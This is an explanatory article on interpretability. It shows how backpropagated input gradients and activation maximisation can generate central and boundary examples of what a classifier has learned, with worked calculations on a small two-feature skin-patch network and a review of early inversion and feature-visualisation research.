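# Using gradients to generate central and boundary examples of what a neural network has learned

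## What central and boundary examples are

A neural network that classifies inputs learns its categories from data, and often nobody can state the rule it ends up applying. People can still study a category by looking at central examples, which are inputs well inside it, and boundary examples, which are inputs at or near the point where the network's answer changes. A computer can search for both by using calculus to work out how small changes to each part of an input would change the network's output, then altering the input step by step towards the middle of the category or towards its edge.

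Human experts have the same trouble with rules. A doctor says that a patch of skin worries her because it is "dark and irregular". A colleague can follow her reasoning, but "irregular" is hard to define. Definitions such as "ragged outline", "uneven colour" or "lopsided shape" would each include some patches she considers regular and exclude some she considers irregular. She could explain the word better with a few photographs of plainly irregular patches and a few of doubtful ones. The computer scientist Alan Dix gives this example in *An AIX Kitbag* (Dix, 2017, revised 2018), a discussion document on ways of making machine learning understandable. He argues that a decision can be explicit even when the words in it make sense only through examples. In *Sufficient Reason* (Dix, 2018), the notes to a later keynote, he adds that people rarely give each other precise explanations anyway. For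 example, a diner can say he skipped the steak because he "wanted something lighter" without having to define "lighter".

### A network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. A colour photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high, for example, goes in as 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of many small units. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In a simple network, a unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards, while the activations vary with the input.

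The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits z into class probabilities p:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n))

If a skin patch gets a logit of 2 for "irregular" and 0 for "regular", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits tie and no other class has a higher logit. With only two classes, both probabilities are 0.5 there. If the input is a single number, the boundary may be a single point. For the photograph, it is typically a surface of 119,999 dimensions, which is impossible to draw, so people look at individual photographs from either side of it instead.

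Dix cuts the network in two at one of its hidden layers:

activation = f_low(input)

output = f_high(activation)

In the doctor's case, f_low turns a picture of skin into words such as "dark" and "irregular", and f_high turns those into "worrying". The proposal is to replace f_high with a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, and to use sets of examples for f_low, because it produces the words that can't be defined.

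### Dix's test and his proposal for a search

Dix's test for sorting examples uses only the network's outputs. One generates many inputs, alters each in various ways, and runs the network on the altered versions. An example is central if its class stays the same throughout, and it is a boundary example if even small alterations change its class. Dix uses the term "penumbra of the boundary" for the examples in between, whose class changes only under larger alterations.

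The person running the test has to decide how to measure changes, which changes count as small or large, and how many to try. Dix suggests Hamming distance (the number of positions at which two inputs differ) or another suitable measure. Hamming distance works well for a form with yes-or-no answers but poorly for photographs, because brightening every pixel by an invisible amount would count as the largest change possible. Even if a hundred random changes leave the class the same, the next one might not, so the test can only show that an example is central with respect to the changes tried.

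Dix thought the results would help people understand the classes and could also be used to train a second, more readable classifier, which could learn a good deal from boundary cases. He suggested running the same test on hidden layers, where the classes are implicit groupings in the activations and may have no name. Central and boundary cases there could give a person some idea of what "irregular" means inside the network.

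This test is slow. Testing a thousand photographs with a hundred alterations each takes 100,000 runs of the network, and it only grades the original photographs, which may include nothing very central or close to the boundary. Dix suggests searching for better examples. When a network is trained, backpropagation computes derivatives that show how the output responds to each weight, and the training program uses them to improve the weights. Dix points out that the same procedure gives the derivatives for inputs and activations "as a freebie". The input gradient is the set of derivatives of a chosen output or activation with respect to every number in the input, with the weights held fixed. A program can use it to adjust the input so that the chosen output or activation increases. Dix doubts that anyone can fully invert a network, going straight back from "irregular" to the pictures that would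 produce it, but he thinks the derivatives may help the search for central and boundary cases. He writes that the precise rules for a fuzzy distinction like "irregular" may be hard to grasp, "but examples may make it obvious".

That last remark is a conjecture. Dix warns at the start of the document that it mixes techniques he has used himself, others that are in use elsewhere or very likely to work, and some that are "more speculative". He does not say which group this one belongs to, and he reports no experiment on it. *Grey-Box Techniques*, a later web version of that part of the document, repeats the proposal almost word for word without adding an experiment. Other researchers had already climbed the input gradient before 2017 to produce images that a network responds to strongly. Dix's contribution was to connect this technique with the question of which examples a person would need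 to see.

The penguin is an awkward case for Dix's perturbation test. Zoologists are certain that a penguin is a bird, and would still be certain if it were slightly taller or greyer, so the test could easily classify it as central. It is at the edge in a different sense, because most birds are not much like it.

### Three meanings of "central"

"Central" can mean the input with the highest score (the strongest example), the input whose class stays the same under the largest alterations (the most stable), or the input most like the other members of the category in the data (the most typical). These can be different inputs, even in a made-up network that takes a single number as its input.

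Let x measure how ragged the outline of a skin patch is, from 0 to 1. The network's score for "irregular" is 0 until x reaches 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.6, then falls slowly to 0.6 at x = 1. The network classifies a patch as irregular when the score is above 0.5, so the boundary is at x = 0.5. Suppose also that most of the irregular patches in the data lie near x = 0.75.

| Meaning of "central" | Where it lies | Distance from the boundary |
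|---|---|---|
| Strongest | x = 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Most typical | x = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Most stable | x = 1 | 0.5 |

A program that increases the score step by step ends at 0.6, Dix's test favours 1, and a doctor asked for a good example would probably pick a patch near 0.75. The program's result is the closest of the three to the edge. Studying the network alone would not lead to the doctor's answer, because typicality depends on which patches actually occur.

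Whichever meaning one chooses, central examples reveal little about where a category stops. Take two simpler networks on the same interval, one with the score x and the other with the score x³. Both scores peak at 1 when x = 1, so the strongest example is the same for both. But the first score crosses 0.5 at x = 0.50, and the second crosses it at the cube root of one half, about 0.79. The networks therefore classify every patch between those points differently, which is nearly three tenths of the whole range. Dix's test can also label the same patch differently for the two networks. Suppose an alteration of 0.05 counts as small and one of 0.2 as large. Then a patch at 0.9 is central for the first network, where the edge is 0.4 away, but in the penumbra for the second, where the edge is only about 0.11 away.

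Boundary examples are more or less enough on their own when the inputs lie on a line. Once a person knows that the boundary is at 0.79 and that irregular patches lie above it, they know how the network classifies every input. With photographs, people need central examples too. A patch on the boundary differs from other patches in thousands of ways at once, so a person looking at it can't tell which of them made its classification uncertain, or what it would look like if it were more irregular. Putting a plainly irregular patch next to it shows how it would have to change to become more irregular.

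### How people learn categories without a rule

There is some reason to expect that people can learn from such examples, because many everyday categories have no rule either. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of 120 everyday things, 20 from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. In four categories, all 20 members shared exactly one listed attribute, and in the other two they shared none. The members overlapped as relatives do, one sharing an attribute with a second and the second sharing a different attribute with a third. An earlier group had rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Items whose attributes appeared in more of the other members got better ratings, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories.

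Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical pieces of furniture (chair, sofa, table, dresser and desk) had 13 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For vehicles the figures were 36 and 2. They suspect that people feel sure a category has defining features, even when they cannot name any, because they are thinking of its most typical members, which share many attributes. A person who saw only central examples of what a network classifies as "irregular" might well become falsely confident that a simple rule defines the category.

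Typical members of everyday categories also tend to lie further from neighbouring categories. Among pictures of chairs, the better examples shared fewer attributes with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67), and the pattern was stronger for cars (−0.86). This may be why people ordinarily use one idea of a good example to cover both typicality and distance from the boundary, but the two don't necessarily go together in a trained network.

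To separate the two, Rosch and Mervis invented categories of strings, each made of five letters and digits. Thirty students learned to tell two categories of six strings apart by pressing one key or another and hearing whether they were right. They learned the categories even though no character appeared in all six strings of a category, and they made the fewest errors on the strings that shared the most with the rest of their category. In one design, they averaged 2.8 errors on these strings and 5.5 on the least typical ones; in another, they averaged 2.4 and 9.5. A further experiment, with 20 students, used strings that were equally typical of their own category but shared characters with the rival category to different degrees. Students averaged 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most.

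These students saw every member of both categories many times, so the error counts show which members are easy to learn, but not whether a teacher should choose the easy ones. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, cites work by Mervis and Pani from 1980 which found that people learn a category more easily when they get typical examples. The chapter also gives the rug as a boundary case. A rug belongs in the house with the chairs and tables but is built and used quite differently, and a person may count it as furniture one day and not the next. A standard image classifier with fixed weights, by contrast, gives the same photograph the same answer every time, even when the call is close, so an observer who sees only the answer has to change the photograph to find out that it was a boundary case.

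## How backpropagation gives derivatives for inputs and hidden activations

Changing the pixels of a photograph one at a time and rerunning the network after each change shows which pixels affect the classification. Backpropagation gives nearly the same information for all the pixels at once. It starts from a chosen output and works back through the network, computing at each layer how much that output would change if any one number in the layer were slightly larger.

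A network with two inputs is enough to show every step. Let x1 be the roughness of a skin patch's edge and x2 its asymmetry, each from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units and one logit, z, for "irregular":

h1 = sigmoid(4·x1 − 2)

h2 = sigmoid(4·x2 − 2)

z = 3·h1 + 3·h2 − 3

probability of "irregular" = sigmoid(z)

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when s is 0. One logit is enough for two classes because the softmax formula for class probabilities reduces to sigmoid(z) when the logit for "regular" is fixed at 0. The network therefore classifies a patch as irregular when z is above 0.

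### The forward pass and the backward pass

For example, a patch at (0.2, 0.4) has a fairly smooth edge and some asymmetry. The forward pass computes values in order from input to output. The first hidden unit's sum is 4 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2, which the sigmoid turns into an activation of 0.231. The second unit's sum is −0.4 and its activation is 0.401. The logit is then 3 × 0.231 + 3 × 0.401 − 3 = −1.10, and the probability is 0.249, so the network classifies the patch as regular.

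The backward pass starts at z. Raising either hidden activation by a small amount raises z by three times that amount, so the derivative of z with respect to each activation is 3. Each activation is a sigmoid of the sum inside its unit. The slope of the sigmoid is h·(1 − h), where h is the activation, which gives 0.178 for the first unit and 0.240 for the second. The chain rule multiplies derivatives along a path, so the derivatives of z with respect to the two sums are 3 × 0.178 ≈ 0.534 and 3 × 0.240 ≈ 0.721.

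Each sum contains a weight multiplied by an input, and the pass can now compute a derivative for either of them:

derivative for the weight = derivative for the sum × input

derivative for the input = derivative for the sum × weight

For the first unit, the weight's derivative is 0.534 × 0.2 = 0.107, and the input's is 0.534 × 4 = 2.13.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative of z |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation h1 | 0.231 | 3 |
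| Hidden activation h2 | 0.401 | 3 |
| Sum inside the first unit | −1.2 | 0.534 |
| Sum inside the second unit | −0.4 | 0.721 |
| Weight on x1 | 4 | 0.107 |
| Weight on x2 | 4 | 0.288 |
| Input x1 | 0.2 | 2.13 |
| Input x2 | 0.4 | 2.88 |

The last two rows are the input gradient, and one can check them without calculus. With x1 at 0.21, z is −1.0801, and with x1 at 0.19, it is −1.1228. The difference in z, divided by the 0.02 change in x1, is about 2.13.

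In a larger network, a unit usually feeds many units in the next layer, and its derivative is the total of what comes back from all of them:

derivative for activation i = sum over j of (derivative for the sum inside unit j × weight from i to j)

This equation appears in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method widely known. They start from the network's error on an example instead of a logit, but the later steps are the same. They compute the derivatives for the activations of one layer, use them to get those for the layer below, and collect the derivatives for the weights "as we go". The method needs the derivatives for hidden activations to compute those for the weights of the lower layers.

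Training doesn't require the input gradient, so backpropagation can stop once it has computed the gradients for the first layer's weights. An input search takes one more multiplication, by those weights. Dix's word "freebie" is therefore accurate for hidden activations and very nearly accurate for inputs.

The backward pass can also start from a hidden unit. In the small network, starting from h1 gives a derivative of 0.71 for x1 and 0 for x2, because x2 (asymmetry) has no connection to h1.

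### Moving the input instead of the weights

Training and input search use the same backward pass, but training adjusts the weights while input search adjusts the input. Williams, who co-wrote the backpropagation paper, described this connection the same year in a conference paper, *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* (1986). He points out that a network relates an input, a set of weights and an output, and that given any two, one can look for the third. Running the network forward finds the output, training finds the weights, and what Williams calls "back-propagation input adjustment" finds the input.

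Suppose that a doctor says the patch at (0.2, 0.4) is irregular after all. A training program would keep the patch as it is and alter the network. If it changed each weight by 0.1 times its derivative, the weights on x1 and x2 would go from 4 to about 4.01 and 4.03, and the constants and the upper weights would move too. The scores of other patches would change as well, which is why training programs normally combine the derivatives from many examples. An input search leaves the network alone and replaces the patch with a slightly different one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of such searches, give the basic rule:

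new input = old input + step size × input gradient

With a step size of 0.1, x1 goes from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1 × 2.13 = 0.413, and x2 goes from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.88 = 0.688. A new forward pass gives z = 0.28 and a probability of 0.570. One step has changed a patch the network classifies as regular into one it classifies as irregular, and a person can compare the two. To raise the probability further, the program computes the gradient at the new patch and takes another step.

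Dix mentions climbing on the activations as well as on the inputs. Backpropagation already provides the derivatives for this, but it can lead to activations that no input would produce. A step of size 0.3 from the same patch would take h1 to 1.13 and h2 to 1.30, but a sigmoid never goes above 1, so no patch could produce these activations. Changing the input avoids this because the network then computes the activations from it.

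### What a gradient costs

The alternative to a backward pass is to perturb the inputs one at a time. In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a magazine article for programmers, Klimasauskas describes this as a way to explain a network's decisions. For each input, the program runs the network once with a small amount added to the original value and once with the same amount subtracted, then divides the difference in the output by the total change in the input.

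This method works well for a credit application with a few fields. For the photograph with 120,000 numbers, it takes 240,000 runs of the network to get one gradient. An ascent of a hundred steps needs a new gradient at each step, so it would take 24 million runs.

The amount of computation in a backward pass hardly depends on the number of inputs, except that more inputs make the network itself take more computation to run. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, report that computing the gradient of a single output takes less than six times as many operations as running the function once, and typically two or three times as many. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the usual figure as four or five times. Even at six times, the hundred-step ascent would take about as much computation as 600 runs of the network.

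The saving comes from the order of the multiplications. The chain rule expresses the input gradient as a product of tables of derivatives, one for each layer, and multiplying from either end gives the same answer. Starting at a single output requires carrying only one row through the calculation, whereas starting at the input requires carrying a column for each of the 120,000 inputs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recommends working backwards when a function has more inputs than outputs and forwards when it has more outputs than inputs. Separate gradients for a thousand logits would take about a thousand times as much work as one, which would shrink the advantage, but this rarely matters because a search normally follows one number at a time.

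The backward pass needs more memory because it uses the slopes from the forward pass, so the program has to keep each layer's intermediate values until the backward pass reaches that layer. *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, lists this and the greater difficulty of writing the software as the method's main drawbacks.

Perturbation is still useful when a person can run a network but has no access to its weights, or wants to measure the effect of a change that is not small, such as switching from renting a house to owning one. It also works on functions that have no useful derivative. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) discusses one such function, local binary patterns, an older way of describing an image by recording which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it. A slight change in brightness usually leaves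 all of these yes-or-no answers the same, and when one does change, it flips abruptly, so methods that follow gradients can't be used.

### Where the signal fails

The backward pass multiplies by the slope of every unit it goes through, so a unit on a flat part of its curve makes the derivative through it close to zero. Sigmoids are nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the first hidden unit were sigmoid(40·x1 − 20), which switches from almost 0 to almost 1 around x1 = 0.5. At x1 = 0.2 its sum would be −12, and the derivative of z with respect to x1 would be about 0.0007 instead of 2.13. A step of size 0.1 would then move x1 by less than a ten-thousandth. Roughness would still have a large effect that this gradient barely reflects, since raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase z by almost 3.

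Gradients can shrink further with depth. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so a path through ten sigmoids multiplies the gradient by at most about one millionth, unless large weights offset the shrinkage.

Many networks instead use rectified units, which output their sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1 and passes the signal back unchanged, but an inactive one has a slope of 0. If both hidden units of the small network were rectified, their sums at (0.2, 0.4) would still be −1.2 and −0.4, so both would be inactive and both input derivatives would be 0. A search starting there could not move, although the patch at (0.8, 0.4) would have a logit of 0.6 and count as irregular. A large network usually has some active units for any given input, so its gradient is rarely zero everywhere, but the gradient carries no information about features that only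 the inactive units would respond to.

Dix mentions that some early researchers "hardened" the units of a trained network, replacing the smooth sigmoids with on-off switches to make the network easier to understand. He notes that the smooth curve is needed for learning but not for using the network afterwards. Input search also needs the smooth curve, because a hardened network has an input gradient of zero almost everywhere, even if it classifies every patch as before.

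The choice of output also matters, because the probability is a sigmoid of the logit and its derivatives shrink as the network becomes more certain. When the logit z is 10, the slope of the probability is about 0.00005, so a program that climbs the probability will almost stop there. Climbing the logit instead can avoid this. Klimasauskas found the same pattern when he trained a small network with sharp boundaries and perturbed its inputs. The output was most sensitive to an input near a border and changed little elsewhere. He suggests increasing the size of the perturbation until the output responds. This can carry a search across a flat region, which a derivative can't do because it measures only the local slope.

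Even a large gradient is accurate only near the current input. At (0.2, 0.4), the gradient predicts that the step of size 0.1 will raise z by 1.29, and the actual rise is 1.38. For a step a tenth as long, the predicted rise is 0.129 and the actual rise is 0.131. For a step ten times as long, the gradient predicts a rise of nearly 13, which is impossible because z cannot exceed 3 in this network.

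The gradient also does not rank the features by their importance to the network. Asymmetry has the larger derivative at this patch, 2.88 against 2.13, only because 0.4 is closer than 0.2 to the steepest part of the sigmoid. The network treats the two features identically, so the derivatives would swap at (0.4, 0.2). Klimasauskas likewise notes that income may decide one credit application and home ownership another, so his results for one applicant hold only for that applicant.

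The units affect the direction of the step too. If the program measured roughness from 0 to 100 and left asymmetry on its old scale, the derivative for roughness would fall to 0.0213 per point. A step of size 0.1 would then move roughness by about 0.002 points out of 100, so the search would at first change almost only asymmetry. The problem is less obvious with photographs because all pixels share one scale, but that scale is still a choice.

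### Early work on running networks backwards

Williams tried input adjustment on a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg had trained to pronounce English text. NETtalk took in seven characters at a time and gave the speech sound for the middle one. Williams's network took in three characters and covered seven words: "can", "car", "con", "wan", "war", "was" and "won". He trained it until its outputs were essentially perfect, then held the weights fixed and adjusted the input to see whether the network could be used to spell a word from its sounds.

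Each possible letter in each position had its own input unit. Williams set the units for the unknown letters to the same low value, typically 0.1, and gave the network a target sound. The program ran the network forward, sent the error back to the input units, and adjusted their values to reduce it. It usually did this 50 times with a step size of 0.1. For each position, the program then chose the letter whose unit had the highest value. To go on to the next sound, it moved the letters one place to the left and repeated the process from there.

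The right letter for a vowel often depended on a consonant that had not yet come. After the first two sounds of "was", the best letters were "wos", a mixture of "won" and "was" that is not one of the seven words. The vowel then changed to "a" if the final sound was z and stayed "o" if it was n. Williams reports that the correct vowel always became the clear favourite once the deciding sound was available. He adds that the network was very small and the problems simple, and that he would like to see the same test on a much larger network.

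"Wos" shows that an input can produce the right output without resembling anything in the training data. Williams recognised that the problem generally has many solutions, and suggested looking for the one nearest to a given starting point, or for one that also satisfies other requirements. In the small skin network, for example, the patches (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) both give a logit of exactly 0, as do infinitely many others. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveyed the field, including methods that evolve a population of inputs to find many solutions at once.

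Alexander Linden and Jörg Kindermann arrived at the same idea independently. In a Usenet post titled *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) credits Williams with the first publication he could find, and dates his own work with Kindermann on handwritten digits to 1988 and 1989. Their 1989 conference paper, *Inversion of Multilayer Nets*, pointed out that inversion easily produces counterexamples very close to the boundaries between classes. A person could label each one correctly and add it to the training set to move the boundary.

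Dix proposed something similar almost thirty years later, with people looking at generated boundary cases, but he wanted them to understand the network, whereas Linden and Kindermann wanted them to correct it. Inversion later became a method of explanation as well. *Neural network explanation using inversion* presents HYPINV, an algorithm that calculates inputs that produce a desired output and uses them to extract rules in the form of hyperplanes, the flat surfaces that divide an input space in two. The rules can be made as faithful to the network as desired, but making them more faithful also makes them more complicated. HYPINV gives its user these rules, whereas Dix's user would get the inputs themselves.

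## Climbing to the input that scores highest

Williams adjusted an input until the network gave a chosen sound. To find the strongest example of a category, we instead change the input step by step to raise one number, such as the logit for "irregular", as high as it will go. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues called this activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009).

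### The algorithm

The person running the search first makes five choices:

1. the target, which is the logit, probability or activation to raise
2. the starting input, such as random noise, a blank image or a real photograph
3. the step size
4. a limit on the size of the input, such as a fixed range for each pixel
5. a stopping rule, such as a number of steps, a score to reach, or the point where the score hardly rises any more

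The program then runs the network on the current input, computes the gradient of the target with respect to the input, adds the gradient times the step size to the input, and applies the limit. It repeats these steps until it meets the stopping rule.

A complete example run uses the small skin network with two sigmoid units. The target is the logit z, the starting point is the patch at (0.2, 0.4), and the step size is 0.1. The limit sets any feature above 1 back to 1.

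| Step | Roughness x1 | Asymmetry x2 | Logit z | Probability of "irregular" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.10 | 0.249 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.66 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 0.903 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 0.908 |

Both derivatives are positive everywhere in this network, so the search increases both features until it reaches the limit at the corner (1, 1).

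Searches on photographs take longer. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a thesis on medical imaging, Carloni (2025) started from random noise 224 pixels square, and the score had levelled off by about 2,000 steps. He ran the search six times from the same noise with the same settings and got six somewhat different images. His results varied even when he fixed the seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices.

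### Two early versions

Erhan and colleagues studied what hidden units had learned in networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They searched for the image that maximized a unit's activation, which they measured as the sum before the sigmoid to avoid the sigmoid's flat ends. Each search began with random pixel values between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the image so that its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) equalled the average norm of the images in the dataset. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

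A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so the image of a given norm that activates it most is a picture of its weights, and no search is needed. In higher layers, the search could end at many different local maxima. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same image, even in the third layer. Some units trained on digits produced shapes a little like digits, and some trained on natural image patches produced corners. On patches 20 pixels square, however, the searches no longer converged on one image. The researchers suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those were so simple.

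Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to the classes of a network trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection labelled with 1,000 categories. Instead of fixing the norm, they subtracted a penalty from the logit:

maximise: logit(image) − λ × (sum of squared pixel values)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network was trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an image of zeros represented that average. The researchers started the search from this image and added the average back at the end. The results contained recognisable parts of objects in the chosen class, often with several views or parts in one picture.

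### Why the search needs a limit

Without a limit, the search may have no end. Take a network of rectified units that adds no constants to its sums. Doubling the input doubles every sum in the first layer. The activations of the rectified units then double too, and the same happens in each layer up to the logit:

z(a·x) = a·z(x) for any positive number a

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that in most feedforward ReLU networks without bias terms, doubling every pixel value in an image doubles its logit. If any image has a positive logit, its doubled version has a higher one, so no image scores highest. This is an idealisation, because *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) points out that ReLU networks without bias terms can only represent functions that scale in this way, which excludes nearly everything one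 would want a network to learn.

Adding constants breaks the exact doubling but doesn't create a maximum. If the two hidden units of the skin network were rectified instead of sigmoid, the logit for a patch with both features equal to t would be 24t − 15 for t above 0.5. The logit would be 9 when t is 1, 33 when t is 2 and 81 when t is 4, although a roughness of 4 is meaningless on a scale that ends at 1.

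Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, the gaps between the logits widen, and the probability of one class approaches 1. This holds for almost any starting input, provided no two logits have identical slopes in a region. The theorem does not determine which class wins, but a search can choose a direction in which its target does.

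Hein and colleagues contrast rectified networks with radial basis function networks, which give the classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training examples. The logits of a radial basis function network are sums of bumps centred on those examples, and the bumps shrink towards zero with distance. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gets a similar effect in rectified networks by adding an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the data.

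Pixels in a real photograph have a minimum and a maximum value, so a search that stays within this range always has a highest-scoring image. Hein and colleagues accordingly note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Researchers still have to choose between a pixel range, a fixed norm and a penalty. In a network without constants, the last two lead to the same picture, apart from its contrast. If u is an image of norm 1 with a positive logit z(u), and the search multiplies it by a, the penalised score is a·z(u) − λa². This is greatest when a = z(u)/(2λ), where it equals z(u)²/(4λ). The penalised search therefore finds the image with the highest logit for its norm, and λ affects only the contrast. If the network has constants, the norm of the image can also affect what it shows.

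### Climbing the logit or the probability

A class probability depends on the differences between logits, so it can rise without any rise in the logit of the class itself. Here is an example with one target class and two rivals:

| Situation | Target logit | Each rival's logit | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Target rises | 4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Rivals fall | 2 | −1 | 0.91 |
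| All fall, rivals furthest | 1 | −2 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the image contains less evidence for the target class than it did at the start, but its probability is much higher. The gradient shows how the search divides its effort. It is simplest to write for the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient points in the same direction:

gradient of log p(k) = gradient of z_k − sum over all classes j of (p(j) × gradient of z_j)

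The sum includes class k itself. At the starting point in the table, the right-hand side equals 0.42 times the target's gradient minus 0.21 times each rival's. The rivals' weights always add up to the target's weight, so half of the total weight goes toward lowering the other classes' scores.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit for this reason. When they maximized the probability instead, the images were less visually striking. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also maximized the logit, but for more recent networks. They ran 1,000 steps, with measures to reduce noise, on three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and on a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to the others. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's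 images were more diffuse, with less clear shapes.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making such images, reports that logits give better-looking images than probabilities and suggests another explanation, which is that a search may have more trouble making progress through the softmax formula. A reformulation meant to ease that trouble gave no better images than the raw probabilities did. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since it was only one attempted remedy.

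There is also a case for climbing the probability. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that raising one class's logit can raise a similar class's logit even more. The hartebeest and the impala are both African antelopes, so a search that climbs the hartebeest logit may end on an image that the network classifies as an impala. Such an image would be a poor central example of "hartebeest". Climbing the probability favours features that separate the two animals, but may leave out shared features that a person would expect to see, such as four legs and a brown coat. Someone who climbs the logit should at least check that the chosen class scores highest.

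The choice matters less in the skin network because it has only one logit. The probability always rises with that logit, so both are highest at the same patch.

### Unrecognisable images that score highly

A high score does not guarantee an image that people can recognise. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested this on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on handwritten digits. Both networks are now outdated, and AlexNet's first guess was wrong on 42.6% of test photographs.

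One experiment started from the average ImageNet photograph with a little noise added, then followed the gradient to raise the probability of a class until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. AlexNet's median confidence in its answers for 50,000 real photographs was only 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it classified correctly. Using confidence to measure centrality would therefore rank these images above most real photographs of the same things.

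Most of their experiments used no gradients. A program made random changes to a set of images and kept any image that scored a higher probability for some class than every earlier image had. One version changed pixels independently, and another changed small formulas that computed a colour from a pixel's position, which tended to produce regular patterns.

| Network | How the program made images | Generations | Median confidence |
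|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns from formulas | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns from formulas | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Although the median for independent pixels on AlexNet was low, 45 of the 1,000 classes still got static-like images that scored at least 99%. These results also mean that a search can find unrecognisable images even without computing gradients.

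The patterned images were often easier to understand once a person knew the class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had orange against blue. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so it can leave out the rest of the object and may repeat a useful feature many times. When they removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often dropped slightly. They also suggest that a classifier can assign a class a much larger region of the space of possible images than real examples of the class occupy, so a search can find images that are far from the region's boundary but don't resemble any real photograph.

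They then tried to stop the networks from being fooled by retraining them with the unrecognisable images as a separate class. After one round, AlexNet's median confidence for new patterned images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. After fifteen rounds on LeNet, the program was still finding new images that fooled the network.

Networks that classify well can also produce images like these. Carloni trained a network to tell male from female patients in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 79.79% when he retrained only the last layer and 95.81% when he retrained the whole network, but he found the generated images harder to interpret after the full retraining. Adding penalties based on the symmetry, brightness and noise of real X-rays generally didn't help. For photographs, researchers have had more success with priors, which keep the search closer to real images.

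### Strong but not typical

In the skin network, the search works correctly but still produces an atypical result. Suppose the irregular patches in the data centre on (0.75, 0.75), where the network gives a patch a probability of 0.800. The search ends at (1, 1), where the probability is 0.908. A patch there is as rough and asymmetrical as the scales allow, and clinics may never see one like it.

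Starting from a typical patch doesn't solve this. One step of size 0.1 from (0.75, 0.75) leads to about (0.99, 0.99), nearly at the corner. The network has learned that more roughness and more asymmetry both count towards "irregular", and the gradient doesn't show how often each combination occurs.

Photographs have many more than two features, so a search can collect evidence in more ways. Carloni ran the search for 10,000 steps on an image about three and a half times the usual width and height. His result for "lemon" contained whole lemons and cut slices, some close up and some far away. Each of these might be typical of lemon photographs, but a photograph with all of them would be unusual. His image for "llama" contained diamond-shaped wire mesh, probably because many training photographs showed llamas behind fences.

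Erhan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they compared two ways of studying a hidden unit. One of their networks could generate images as well as process them, so they switched a unit on and let the network produce samples. These looked much more like real digits than the images from activation maximisation. They concluded that the methods complement each other. The maximised image shows a feature but leaves the viewer to think of examples that have it, whereas the viewer of the samples has to work out what they have in common.

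### Strong but not stable

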